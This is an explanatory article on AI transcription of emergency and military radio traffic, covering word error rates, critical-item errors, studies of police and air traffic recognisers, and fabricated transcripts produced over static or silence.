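# AI in military and emergency radio: transcription errors, misinterpretation, delay and recovery

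## How emergency and military radio works, and where AI is added

Coast guards, police forces, fire and ambulance services and armies coordinate much of their work by voice over radio. One person speaks briefly, everyone else on the channel hears it, and some of them act within seconds. For most of radio's history, only the equipment stood between speaker and listeners. Companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) that transcribes, summarises or translates radio speech, removes noise from it, or raises an alert when it detects a particular word, and a few services have begun to test such software. It could catch a call for help that a busy dispatcher missed, but it could also put a wrong position on a rescuer's screen. How either happens depends a good deal on the radio itself.

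### One speaker, many listeners

Most of this traffic runs over push-to-talk radio, a shared voice channel on which one person speaks at a time while holding down a button. On most sets, the speaker cannot hear the channel until they release the button. A confused listener therefore cannot interrupt and has to wait to ask a question. If two people transmit at once on marine VHF, which is analogue, the stronger signal usually suppresses the weaker one, and if the two are about equal, listeners hear a garbled mixture. The speakers may never learn that this happened. On many police and fire systems, a computer instead assigns the channel, and the second person to press the button hears a refusal tone.

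People keep messages short because each transmission occupies the channel for everybody. A dispatcher may have a dozen units on one channel, and an officer who spends thirty seconds describing a parked car can delay a colleague who needs help. A listener who misses a word in ordinary conversation can usually work it out from the rest, but a short message such as "send two to the north gate" provides little context for doing so.

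A radio can show that it transmitted, and some digital systems confirm that another radio received the signal, but nothing in the channel proves that anyone understood the message. The operator is the person who listens and acts, whether a coast guard watch officer, a dispatcher, a military radio operator or a responder in the field. An operator who does not reply may be out of range, have both hands full, or have misheard the message and already be acting on what they heard. Control rooms generally record their channels, but skippers and firefighters usually have no replay, so they lose a missed word unless someone repeats it.

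### Sea, street and battlefield

Marine VHF (very high frequency) is the short-range voice radio that most vessels carry, from container ships to many small yachts. Coast guards listen around the clock to Channel 16, the international channel for distress and first contact, and ships within range can also hear and answer distress calls. The signal travels roughly in a straight line, so a handheld set in a small boat may reach only a few miles, while a coast station with a high aerial covers tens of miles. Many modern sets also have a distress button that sends the vessel's identity, and its position if the set has one, as data. The caller gives the other details by voice, including what has gone wrong, how many people are aboard and what help they need. BlueTech around the world's *Can AI save lives at sea?* (2025), a podcast episode about software for such calls, attributes the weaknesses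 of VHF under stress to accents, missing information and the lack of a replay. It also describes a newer problem, which is that apps have made boats easy to rent and so put more people on the water with little radio training.

Police, fire and ambulance crews are trained users, but they talk in worse conditions. A firefighter may speak through a breathing mask next to a running pump, and a police officer may speak while running. Their systems sort users into talk groups, each a virtual channel for one district or one incident, and a dispatcher often follows several at once. Most newer systems are digital. Many North American agencies use Project 25 (P25), a standard in which a part of the radio called a vocoder compresses all speech into few bits and rebuilds it at the other end. Any software that works on the received audio therefore starts from a reconstruction of the voice.

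Combat net radio is the voice radio that battlefield units use to talk with each other and their headquarters. All the stations on one frequency form a net, and a control station decides who speaks when traffic is heavy. The radios usually encrypt speech, and many change frequency many times a second to make jamming and interception harder. Soldiers use changing call signs in place of names. Reports follow set formats. For example, a request for medical evacuation commonly has nine numbered lines in a fixed order, so an operator who misses line three knows which line to ask for.

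### Procedure that protects meaning

All three fields use much the same methods to make speech clear over noise. The phonetic alphabet (Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and so on) replaces letters that sound alike, such as B, D and P, with words that are easier to tell apart. Speakers give numbers digit by digit, and many say "niner" for nine because "nine" and "five" are easy to confuse over a bad link.

Fixed phrases also help by limiting what a listener has to expect. "Over" means that the speaker has finished and wants an answer, and "out" means that the exchange has ended. "Roger" means only that the listener received the message. It doesn't promise action; the military word for that is "wilco". It is also weak evidence of understanding, since a person can sincerely say "roger" to something misheard. "Say again" asks for a repetition, and an operator can ask for only part of the message, as in "say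 again all after position", which takes a few seconds where a full repeat would take twenty. Soldiers avoid saying "repeat" because on an artillery net it is an order to fire the same mission again.

The strongest of these habits is readback, in which the receiver repeats the message so that the sender can correct it. It is the only routine that checks whether the receiver understood what the sender meant. But it takes time, and people under pressure skip it.

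### A sample call

An invented distress call shows what an operator has to get right. It comes in on channel 16:

"Mayday mayday mayday, this is fishing vessel Nora Jane, position five one degrees two five minutes north, zero eight degrees three one minutes west, taking water, three persons on board, over."

A textbook mayday gives the vessel's name three times and adds its call sign. This skipper has left things out, as frightened people often do, and says the name only once.

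A critical item is a part of a message that changes the response if it is wrong: a position, a call sign, a number, a negation or an order. In this message, the critical items are the vessel's name, the two coordinates and the number of people. If "this is" or "over" were lost in static, the rescue would go ahead unchanged.

The position is about ten nautical miles off the south coast of Ireland. One minute of latitude is one nautical mile, so an operator who writes "two nine" instead of "two five" sends the lifeboat four miles too far north. One minute of longitude is about 0.62 of a nautical mile at that latitude, so writing "three nine" instead of "three one" moves the search by about five miles. These small errors are more dangerous than a large one because either wrong position is still open sea where a fishing boat might well be. If "west" became "east", the Nora Jane's position would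 be in the hills of western Germany, and anyone who plotted it would see the mistake at once.

### From sound to text

Almost every tool that companies now add to radio begins with automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text. A typical modern recogniser works in two stages. An encoder cuts the audio into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long, measures how much energy each slice contains at each pitch, and converts the slices into lists of numbers that represent each sound in the context of the sounds around it. A decoder then produces the text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, based on the encoded sound and the text so far. With x for the sound and y₁ to y_T for the pieces of text, the probability of a whole transcript is P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T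 | y₁, …, y_(T−1), x), and the software outputs a sequence with a high probability. Context helps a lot with some words. After "five one degrees two five minutes", the only sensible continuations are "north" and "south", so the recogniser can choose between them from very little sound. Context helps much less with the digits, because "two five minutes" and "two nine minutes" are about equally ordinary phrases and only the sound can distinguish them. When the sound is too poor to decide, the recogniser usually still outputs something, and the patterns in its training data largely determine what. Designs differ in how much they rely on context, but all of them learn from examples, and most recorded speech sounds very different from radio traffic on marine channel 16.

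### Alongside the channel and in the channel

AI can be added to a radio system in two places. AI alongside the channel works on a copy of the audio while the operator still hears the original. AI in the channel produces output that replaces what the operator would have heard. The same speech recogniser can be used in either place, so the difference is more in the wiring and the working routine than in the type of model.

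| Function | What reaches the operator | Place | What the operator can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Text of each transmission | Alongside | The voice just heard, or the recording |
| Keyword alert | A flag when a word such as "mayday" comes up | Alongside | The voice just heard, or the recording |
| Summary | A few lines that cover many transmissions | Alongside | The transcript and the recording, given time |
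| Form filling | A position, unit or address in the incident record | Alongside | The voice just heard, or the recording |
| Noise removal | Filtered sound | In | Nothing, unless the system also offers the unfiltered sound |
| Translation into a synthetic voice | A machine voice in the operator's language | In | The original voice, if the system plays it and the operator knows some of the language |
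| Text sent instead of speech | Words on a screen | In | Nothing, unless the audio follows |

In the Nora Jane example, suppose a transcript shows "two nine minutes north" but the watch officer heard "two five". The conflict gives the officer a reason to ask. Now suppose the skipper speaks only Spanish, and the officer hears the position from an English synthetic voice. If that voice says "two nine", the officer has only that version, spoken clearly and calmly, with no static on the digit to suggest doubt. A readback to the skipper could still expose an error if the skipper understands it, but the readback has to pass through the same translator. AI in the channel also tends to delay speech while processing it.

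Noise removal looks like the mildest item in the table and may well make a weak voice easier to follow, but it can also remove a cue that listeners use, because a scratchy word is one they know to check. Computer Weekly's *Motorola Solutions looks to boost public safety with expanded Assist AI* describes an emblem that marks information from AI so that control room staff can verify it. The same package filters background noise out of emergency calls. Filtered sound, unlike text on a screen, has no obvious place for an emblem.

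The boundary between the two arrangements is less firm than the table suggests, because AI alongside the channel keeps its advantage only while a person is listening. Prepared, a company that is now part of Axon 911, offers dispatch staff software to "monitor every channel and talk group at once", which no person can do. On channels that nobody is following, the software still works on a copy and the original still exists, but the operator knows only what is in the alert or transcript, much as with AI in the channel. A false alert leads someone to play the recording and find the mistake, but if the software misses a call, nobody has a reason to play the recording. An alert that works some of the time may still be a real gain on these channels, since realistically no one would otherwise have heard the call.

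### Who uses it, who is testing it and who plans to

The most recent broad figure comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, reported in December 2026 by Carey (2026) in *Survey*. It found that 42% of 911 centres, the North American control rooms for emergency calls, are using, piloting or evaluating AI. This figure does not measure AI use in radio, and it combines centres that rely on a tool every night with those still evaluating one. The respondents thought that AI should start with routine tasks such as call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts is taking roughly that route, phasing in AI for non-emergency calls and multilingual support, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

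The AI tools that are clearly in use handle telephone calls. In March 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a list of examples. Hamilton County in Tennessee has software that detects certain keywords and alerts supervisors to critical incidents, so that they can follow the call live. Orleans Parish in Louisiana uses live translation and transcription. CISA says this lets staff process calls 70% faster because they no longer need an outside translator, but it does not explain how this was measured. It also says that most centres with AI tools have noise reduction, speech recognition or both.

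A telephone call is an easier case than radio in several ways. Two people share the line, each can interrupt, and the call taker can keep asking until the address makes sense. Evidence that transcription helps with calls is therefore encouraging for radio, but it does not show that transcription helps there too.

Motorola Solutions sells radio transcription as part of its *Dispatcher Assist Suite*, which includes live transcripts of traffic from units in the field. In its overview of the wider product family, the company gives the purpose as fewer repeat transmissions and fewer missed requests. Both aims make sense, since a dispatcher who can reread a message need not ask a busy officer to repeat it. But these are the vendor's aims, and the customer it quotes in support of the suite, an administrator in Sumter County, Florida, praises the transcription and summaries of calls, not of radio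 traffic.

Two American cities have announced plans to use AI on emergency radio traffic. Metro Nashville's emergency communications department has transcribed calls since June 2024, and CISA reported that it planned to launch AI-powered radio monitoring in late summer 2025. Prepared (2024) announced the call transcription when it launched, along with translation, call summaries and tools for supervisors. Without a report of its launch, it is unclear whether the radio monitoring ever went live. CBS News' *Baltimore City 911 dispatch will use AI tech to improve emergency responses* reports that Baltimore's emergency call centre, which takes about 3,500 calls a day, also planned to adopt software from Prepared, with features including live transcription of radio traffic. The announcement does not show whether dispatchers went on to use all of these features.

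The clearest military example is a prototype that the Australian Army and Microsoft built to transcribe combat net radio, identify the sender and recipient of each message, and extract its meaning, so that commanders could search the traffic and view the results on a dashboard. The headquarters of the Army's 3rd Brigade was the test user. The stated aim was to "infer insights about the battle", and every inference would depend on the words the recogniser produced. Microsoft acknowledged that the "nuances of radio telephony communications" had required significant customisation to take in, clean and filter the audio, but it gave no accuracy figure. iTnews' *Australian Army runs AI over combat radio comms* largely relays the company's account and so adds little independent support. It is unclear what became of the prototype afterwards, or whether soldiers ever relied on it.

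The company Vaiata Dynamics has worked with the CROSS, the French regional centres that coordinate maritime rescue. The podcast BlueTech around the world traces the project to a distress call during a sailing trip and a 48-hour hackathon, which produced a prototype with speech-to-text, call classification, searchable logs and an overview for supervisors. The podcast uses the term "mission-critical deployment", but the work it describes is joint development and time on site with the watch staff, which is closer to a trial. The developers say that general-purpose AI failed at sea and that they had no relevant recordings to train on until the rescue centres supplied annotated maritime data.

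## Mistranscription: when the transcript has the wrong words

A mistranscription is a transcript that gets the words wrong or leaves out some of what was said. A wrong digit can carry over into any summary, alert or incident record that software builds from the transcript. Several research groups have measured transcription errors on real police and public safety radio. On Chicago police radio, unmodified speech recognisers had error rates of roughly 50%, which fell to a little over 25% after training on local recordings. How much these errors matter to a dispatcher depends on which words are wrong.

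### Word error rate

The usual measure is word error rate (WER). A person listens to the recording and writes a reference transcript. Scoring software then finds the smallest number of single-word changes that would turn the recogniser's text into the reference. If S is the number of substituted words (such as "tire" for "fire"), D the number of omitted words, I the number of added words and N the number of words in the reference, then:

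WER = (S + D + I) / N

A perfect transcript has a word error rate of zero. The rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can add any number of words. If an officer says "copy" and the transcript reads "call me back", the recogniser has substituted one word and added two. That is three errors for one spoken word, or a rate of 300%.

The Nora Jane's distress call has 31 words. Here are two faulty transcripts of it:

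| Fault in the transcript | S | D | I | WER | Effect on the rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two nine minutes north" for "two five minutes north" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/31 = 3.2% | The position moves four nautical miles |
| "this", "is" and "over" are missing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3/31 = 9.7% | None |

The second transcript's word error rate is three times the first's, but any watch officer would prefer the second. A recogniser that made only the first error, but made it in every distress call, could truthfully be called "97% accurate" even though it gave every lifeboat the wrong position.

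The error rate also depends on how researchers combine results from different messages. Suppose a recogniser makes one error in the 31-word call and gets both words of "ten four" wrong in another message. Averaging the two messages' rates gives about 52%, while pooling all the words gives 3 errors in 33 words, or 9%. Both methods appear in the studies below, so a gap between two reported rates may come partly from how they were calculated.

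### Why critical items need their own error rate

A more useful measure for rescue work would be the share of a message's critical items that are wrong or missing in the transcript. The Nora Jane's call has four such items, counting each coordinate separately. The error rate is therefore 25% for the transcript with the wrong latitude and zero for the one without "this is" and "over".

An item should count as wrong if any part of it is wrong, because a position with seven correct digits out of eight is still wrong. If a recogniser got 98% of spoken digits right and its errors were independent, it would get all eight digits right 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time, so about one position in seven would contain an error.

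Researchers in air traffic control have begun to score errors by their consequences. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) lists errors that barely change an ordinary score but do change the outcome. If "BAW123" becomes "BAW132", the wrong aircraft may carry out the instruction. If "after ALPHA" drops out of an otherwise correct command, the pilot loses the condition for acting on it. The same scheme treats "flight level two five zero" and "FL250" as equal, though a plain comparison of words would count several errors. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies similar reasoning to aircraft on the ground, where a wrong runway reference can lead to unauthorised entry. Both papers score software that extracts meaning from words. Recogniser tests could borrow their method, but neither paper gives an error rate for recognisers.

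Call signs are one critical item that has been measured separately. *ATCCaps* (2026), a dataset of air traffic speech, includes a test of a model that matches audio clips to call signs. The model was correct about 89% of the time on this dataset and 76 to 77% on a separate collection from Czech airspace. A speech recogniser already adapted to air traffic had WERs of 14.9% and 20.0% on the same two collections. Its remaining errors often involved long call signs and place names, so its average makes it look more accurate than it is on the words that identify an aircraft or a location.

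Counts of single words on police radio are less informative than counts of whole items, but they support the same conclusion. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine transcripts of 25,893 Baltimore police transmissions. Whisper large-v2, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI, produced "10", "4", "9" and "adam" much less often than the human transcribers did. The numbers belong to ten-codes, the numeric phrases that American police use for routine messages, and "adam" is the letter A in the police phonetic alphabet, so the errors heavily affected the words that carry the message.

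*Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (Srivastava, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with numbers in Chicago. A later Whisper model often gave "twenty" for "two" and "fifty" for "five". Some of these may be differences of notation. If the recogniser writes "25" for the spoken words "two five", the scoring software may expand that to "twenty five" and count an error although the number is right. Other errors are easy for a reader to correct, such as "for" in place of "four", which was the most common confusion of an unmodified recogniser from Nvidia's NeMo family. After further training on Chicago radio, that recogniser made far fewer errors overall, but its most common ones included "six" for "two" and "two" for "three", which no reader can spot from the text alone.

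### Where the errors come from

A conventional voice radio channel carries sound up to roughly 3,000 hertz. This range is enough for vowels but excludes much of the hiss that distinguishes consonants such as F and S. "Five" and "nine" share a vowel, so only their consonants distinguish them, and static easily covers the weak F and V sounds in "five". A speech recogniser trained mostly on full-range recordings has also learned from acoustic detail that the radio does not transmit.

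P25 radio damages speech in a different way. Its vocoder reduces each 20-millisecond slice of speech to a few properties, such as pitch and loudness, which works better for one clear voice than for a voice mixed with a pump or a siren. When interference corrupts some of the bits, the receiver corrects what it can and otherwise repeats an earlier slice or falls silent. Listeners can tell from the static on a weak analogue signal that something is missing, but a damaged digital signal can produce a smooth, incorrect sound, which the recogniser then transcribes as words.

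Noise around the speaker hides weak consonants and makes people shout, which changes their voices. The evidence that filtering out the noise before recognition helps is poor. In Chicago, Srivastava and colleagues found only a weak relationship between estimated audio quality and WER, and concluded that noise removal was unlikely to help much. Filters can also remove parts of the speech that the recogniser needs.

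Speakers often start to talk as they press the button, before the radio is ready to carry speech. This cuts off the start of the message, where a negation often sits. Losing a single syllable can reverse the meaning, as when "No shots fired" becomes "shots fired". A recogniser cannot restore a word it never received, and the remaining text is ordinary English, so a reader cannot tell from it that a word is missing. The studies in this section do not separate clipped speech from other causes of error, so its share of the errors is unknown.

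Frightened people speak faster and at a higher pitch, and they drop the set phrases that would have provided context. The distress-call project *SeaAlert* (2026) lists brevity, noise and stress among the obstacles to automatic analysis. But its test calls use synthesised speech with simulated radio noise, and a synthetic voice sounds calm unless someone designs it to sound stressed.

Accent also affects accuracy. In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025) worked for the Republic of Singapore Air Force on speech with South-East Asian accents, which public collections of air traffic speech largely lack. An unmodified Whisper Small had a WER of 123% on their recordings, compared with 91% and 96% on two other air traffic collections. The recordings also differ in noise and local vocabulary, so accent probably explains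 only part of the gap.

Local words are hard to transcribe even when the audio is good, because a recogniser gives a street name or a ten-code a low probability unless its training data contained it. In Indiana, responders call Interstate 65 "the I", which would be a mistake in most transcripts. *AI Meets Maritime Training* (2025), which describes software for assessing trainee seafarers in Singapore, reports that unmodified Whisper had particular trouble with ports and locations, so the software's developers trained on maritime vocabulary and biased the recogniser towards it. Biasing can recover rare names, but it needs an up-to-date list, and too strong a bias could insert a listed name where the speaker said something else.

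All these problems are worse in a short message, which gives the decoder little other text to go on.

### What happened on real public safety radio

The effect of message length shows most clearly in a Purdue University study for the Indiana Department of Transportation, *Utilizing Emergency Management Audio Messages for Traffic Incident Management Performance Measures*. Gartner, Vajpayee and colleagues (2026) wanted to find crashes on rural stretches of interstate that have few cameras. They used radio scanners to record more than 100,000 transmissions between 12 May and 30 June 2025, and a speech recogniser to search them for words such as "crash" and "mile marker". To measure accuracy, they transcribed 2,907 files (554 minutes of audio) by hand. They then compared three recognisers: two versions of Whisper, which ran on their own computers, and Google's cloud service.

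| Mean WER | All messages | More than 10 words | More than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Turbo | 0.717 | 0.399 | 0.332 |
| Whisper Medium.en | 0.825 | 0.451 | 0.372 |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 0.638 | 0.458 | 0.387 |

The mean WER across all messages does not represent a typical message well. The results formed two clusters, one of fairly accurate transcripts and one with a WER near 1, where the recogniser had failed completely. Most of the transcripts in the second cluster were of short messages. A few transcripts with very many added words raised the mean further. Whisper Turbo, for example, had a median WER of 0.500 but a mean of 0.717.

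Gartner and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of context. In "vehicle fire northbound at the one six five mile marker", each recognised word makes the next easier to choose, but "ten four" gives the recogniser little beyond the sound itself, and in casual speech the two words may last half a second. Short messages are also difficult for Whisper because it processes audio in 30-second chunks. A two-second message leaves most of the chunk silent, and Whisper sometimes fills such silence with words that nobody said. Each mistake also raises the error rate more in a short message, since one wrong word out of two is already 50%.

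Even on messages of more than 20 words, the best recogniser made about one error for every three words spoken. This error rate of 0.332 does not show the recogniser's true accuracy, because it leaves out shorter messages. Many of the short recordings were static or routine acknowledgements, which a traffic centre looking for crashes loses little by ignoring, but a police dispatcher cannot ignore short messages such as "negative", "shots fired" and "officer down".

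The transcripts were still useful. During a lorry fire on 27 June 2025, the system picked up important details from the radio well before the traffic centre knew of the incident. Dispatchers tend to repeat information, so a recogniser that misses a location the first time may catch it the second. That is good enough for finding any mention of a fire, but not for a transcript in which one particular digit has to be right. Older VHF channels also carry far enough for one county's traffic to appear to be another's, so even a word-perfect transcript can lead someone to the wrong county.

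Srivastava and colleagues studied 62,080 Chicago transmissions, about 46 hours of speech, from an online archive of public radio recordings. For the NeMo recogniser they examined most closely, longer messages had lower error rates, but the relationship was weak. One possible reason for the contrast with the Indiana results is the choice of recogniser. The Whisper models added 14 to 17 words for every 100 spoken in the Chicago development data, while that NeMo recogniser added about 4, and added words raise the error rate most in short messages. The Indiana recordings also seem to have included more bursts of noise.

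Recognisers with similar WERs can make quite different kinds of errors. On the same Chicago data, Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 57.4%, of which 15.8 points were omissions and 16.5 were additions. One of the other NeMo recognisers had a WER of 54.9%, with 33.5 points of omissions and only 2.8 of additions. Missing words may well be safer for a dispatcher than words nobody said, because a gap can prompt the dispatcher to ask what was said.

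Newer models have not clearly done better. Molloy and colleagues tested three unmodified recognisers on the Baltimore recordings. Whisper large-v2 averaged a WER of 0.482 per transmission; its successor, large-v3, averaged 0.601; and Qwen-asr-1.7B, a more recent open model with excellent results on standard tests, averaged 0.675. Good results on clean speech are evidently a poor guide to results on police radio. However, the comparison covers only open models of modest size, not the large commercial systems that a vendor might use in 2026.

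Molloy and colleagues found a way to use these bad transcripts to estimate reliably how often police use particular words. People transcribed a fifth of the recordings, and the researchers used the difference between human and machine counts in that fifth to correct the machine counts in the rest. For police keywords in Baltimore, the share with statistically valid estimates rose from 43.0% with the recogniser alone to 56.2% with the correction. A control room could use this method to study a year of traffic, but it can't correct an individual message, because knowing how often a recogniser misses "nine" doesn't identify the messages where it did.

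### People and recognisers on the same damaged audio

Error rates from a recogniser mean little without a comparison, since people mishear radio too. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), Janak, Dozier and colleagues at Columbia University gave the same recordings to people and to speech recognition software. The task was to extract one critical item, a number plate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) paid for the work.

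A synthetic female voice read out 60 New Jersey licence plates in the phonetic alphabet, each with one letter, two digits and three more letters. The researchers encoded the speech with the vocoder of P25 Phase 2, the newer version of the standard, or with AMR wideband, a mobile telephony codec that keeps a wider range of frequencies. They then corrupted the data in bursts of increasing length and turned it back into audio. Twenty-nine people, recruited from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, heard each recording once and typed the plate. Google Speech-to-Text, Whisper Medium and Whisper Large transcribed the same audio. A program then matched each word they produced to the nearest word of the phonetic alphabet, which improved their results by correcting words that were nearly right.

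People did significantly better than Google's recogniser in every condition, and significantly better than both Whisper models in all but three comparisons. Those three were at the lightest level of damage, where the researchers appear to have added no bit errors at all. In them, both Whisper models scored slightly better than people with P25, and Whisper Large scored slightly worse with AMR wideband, but none of these differences was statistically significant. People's advantage was especially clear with long bursts of errors. The paper concludes that Whisper beat people on short bursts in P25 audio, but its own significance tests do not support this. The results suggest instead that the best recognisers matched people on clean audio and fell behind as the signal got worse.

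People were also more accurate with AMR wideband than with P25 at every burst length, and the gap was widest for long bursts. With P25, their accuracy fell with each increase in burst length. A better codec would therefore help human listeners with or without AI.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to a control room. The listeners were untrained and used their own equipment at home. A dispatcher who hears the phonetic alphabet every day would presumably do better, which would widen the human lead. The voice was synthetic, with no accent, fear or engine noise, and real speech might be harder for both people and recognisers, by different amounts. The recognisers had no special training for radio or number plates, and such training would probably narrow the gap.

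Janak and colleagues scored each answer by how many characters someone would have to change to correct it, so a licence plate with one wrong character out of six scored 83%. They argue that part of a plate can still help the police. This is true when officers can combine it with the colour of a car, but the argument would not work for a ship's position.

### What training on local radio gains

Fine-tuning takes a recogniser already trained on general speech and trains it further on recordings from the job, paired with correct transcripts. This raises the probability the model gives to local sounds and phrases, so that it no longer transcribes "ten four" as a more common phrase.

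Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned a NeMo recogniser on 33 hours of transcribed Chicago police radio, which cut its WER on the development data from 53.8% to 27.0%. Its WER was 27.3% on the separate test data and 30 to 31% in two dispatch zones that they had kept out of the training data altogether. Those zones have other speakers, streets and antennas, so the model had learned more than the voices in its training set. However, they share a police force and its codes with the rest of the city, so these results don't show whether the gain would carry over to another force. The researchers warn that other police systems may behave differently.

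A WER of 27% is close to the level at which people disagree. When two people in the Chicago project transcribed the same recordings, the median difference between a professional's transcript and another person's was 25.9%, and for the other transcribers it was 28.9%. Transcribers marked something as unintelligible in about 13% of transmissions. These figures are only loosely comparable with the software's WER, so they do not show that it had reached human level. The transcribers heard long stretches of audio while the software got one transmission at a time, and some of the disagreement came from spelling. The transcribers also were not dispatchers, who know which units are on duty and what they are doing. The figures do show that the reference transcripts contain errors, so some of the recogniser's apparent mistakes may have been correct.

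Molloy and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 on local recordings in Baltimore, but this did not remove the bias against police vocabulary. "10", "4" and "9" were still among the 20 words that the model missed most often. This supports measuring errors on critical items before and after fine-tuning, because a lower average error rate could hide persistent errors on numbers.

Air traffic speech is a harder test of whether the gain carries over to recordings from other sources. Wee and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper Small on about 37 hours of their own South-East Asian recordings. Its WER fell from 123% to 9.8% on test recordings from the same source, but was 51% and 57% on the two outside collections. A larger model, Whisper Large v3 Turbo, scored 11.8% on the same-source recordings and 41% and 52% on the outside ones. Even the outside scores were much better than before fine-tuning, when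 both models had been at 82% or above, so some of what the models learned about controllers' speech did carry over. But a service that bought the recogniser because of the 9.8% figure and used it in another region could get about one error for every two words spoken.

The first question to ask about any accuracy claim is therefore where the test recordings came from. For example, the trade publisher Halldale reports that researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University used recordings from 12 American airports and cut the WER of their aviation recogniser from 80% to less than 15%. The Singapore result makes this drop plausible, but we can't assume the same WER at other airports without knowing whether the test included airports that were absent from the training data.

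The obstacle for coast guards is a shortage of transcribed recordings, because maritime radio traffic is sensitive, regulations restrict its use, and real distress calls are rare. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Search and Rescue* (2025), a conference paper linked to the Irish Coast Guard, proposes building regional datasets for fine-tuning. The aim is to fill in the radio log automatically when Irish watch officers, who run the coast radio stations and also coordinate rescues, are busiest. Regional data should help with place names such as Clew Bay on the west coast, which a general-purpose recogniser could well write as "clue bay". The Singapore figures also support using regional data, and they suggest that an Irish dataset would be of limited use to another country's coast guard.

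Synthetic data could fill part of the gap. In *Generating Realistic, Protocol-Compliant Maritime Radio Dialogues using Self-Instruct and Low-Rank Adaptation*, Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu (2026) used a language model to write distress calls. They started with 100 examples, ten for each of ten kinds of emergency, and gave the model real vessel names and plausible positions at sea. Twenty-six automatic filters rejected calls that had, for instance, the wrong coordinates or an invented identity number. The model took 14,938 attempts to produce 5,000 acceptable calls. After the researchers fine-tuned it on those calls, 87% of the new calls it wrote passed every filter.

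So far, the synthetic calls exist only as text. Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu leave converting them to speech and training recognisers on that speech to future work, so nobody yet knows how much the calls would reduce WER. Their filters also favour calls that follow the international standard phrases. A recogniser trained only on such calls would have little exposure to calls like the one from the Nora Jane's skipper, so the synthetic calls would also need to include omissions, hesitations and incomplete positions. Testing would still require real recordings, because a recogniser can do very well on synthetic speech by learning features specific to the synthetic voice.

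## Fabricated text: when the transcript has words nobody said

Fabricated text, which most researchers call hallucination, is fluent text that has no basis in the audio. It can appear when a recogniser processes static, silence or engine noise from a microphone left open, or after a real message. In tests on recordings without speech, unmodified Whisper models produced words for between 12% and nearly all of the recordings, depending on their type and length. Three newer recognisers from other companies produced text for 25% to 29% of a set of difficult noise clips. No study appears to have measured how often this happens on live emergency or military radio, so any expectation about radio is inferred from other kinds of audio.

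### How it differs from a misheard word

A misheard word sounds similar to what was said. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recogniser that turns "the sky" into "this guy". A reader can often work out the right phrase by saying the wrong one aloud, but this doesn't work for fabricated text because it doesn't correspond to anything that was said.

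*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) includes one recording that produced both kinds of error. The speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper mistranscribed this as "Take the bread and add butter", then added a sentence about softened butter in a large mixing bowl, which matched no sound in the recording.

The boundary is not always this clear. In one example from *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a speaker said that some things about birds "still look like a dinosaur", and the recogniser wrote about things that "look like a diamond sword". The language model that judged the transcripts counted this as a hallucination because it was fluent and off topic, yet "diamond sword" clearly sounds like "dinosaur". Reported rates therefore depend partly on what each study counts as a hallucination. Many experiments avoid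 this problem by using recordings without speech. The correct transcript is then empty, so any text is fabricated, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out.

### Why a recogniser writes over silence

Clear speech rules out nearly every piece of text the decoder could choose next, but static rules out very little. When the audio x is static, P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) is therefore close to P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), the probability of the next piece given only the preceding text. The decoder then produces whatever its training data made likely.

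The decoder prints nothing only if it chooses the "end of text" marker first. It learns to do this only from recordings with empty transcripts. Zolkepli (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that speech collections contain very few such recordings because their makers cut the audio to the parts where someone talks.

Whisper's fabricated phrases show where some of its training data came from. Of the 121,378 fabricated transcripts that Barański and colleagues collected, 25% were "thank you" and another 10% were "thanks for watching", a common ending for online videos. The same sound often led to different text when the researchers changed its length. Length also affected how often Whisper produced any text. On 200 selected sounds, it did so for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips.

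Some recognisers can more easily leave a transcript empty. A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) recogniser labels each short slice of sound with a piece of text or a blank, so a run of blanks produces an empty transcript. Sayed and colleagues tested a CTC recogniser and a related design, a transducer, on about 10,000 recordings of speech, many with echo, distortion or gaps. Among the transcripts that diverged most from the speech, the judge found fluent fabrication in only 1 of 185 from the CTC model and 8 of 116 from the transducer. When the researchers bypassed the last stage of the encoder, the models mostly produced garbled fragments or repetition. A model that loses track of the audio therefore doesn't necessarily invent fluent text. But every recording contained speech, so the test provides little evidence of how the models handle pure static.

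### How an average hides it

Suppose an officer says "ten four" and the recogniser prints "thanks for watching and we will see you in the next video". Scoring software counts two substitutions and ten additions over two spoken words, so the word error rate (WER) is (2 + 0 + 10) / 2 = 600%. A dispatcher would probably ignore this transcript. The WER would also be 600% if the recogniser printed another twelve words, "we have two people in the water and we need an ambulance", but someone might launch a lifeboat in response.

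If the test also includes 999 other ten-word messages with one error each, the WER is 10.0% without the fabricated message. With it, the WER is 10.1% if the tester pools all the words, or 10.6% if the tester averages the WERs of the messages. Nobody could tell from either figure that one transcript was entirely made up. If nobody spoke, the formula divides by zero and gives no result.

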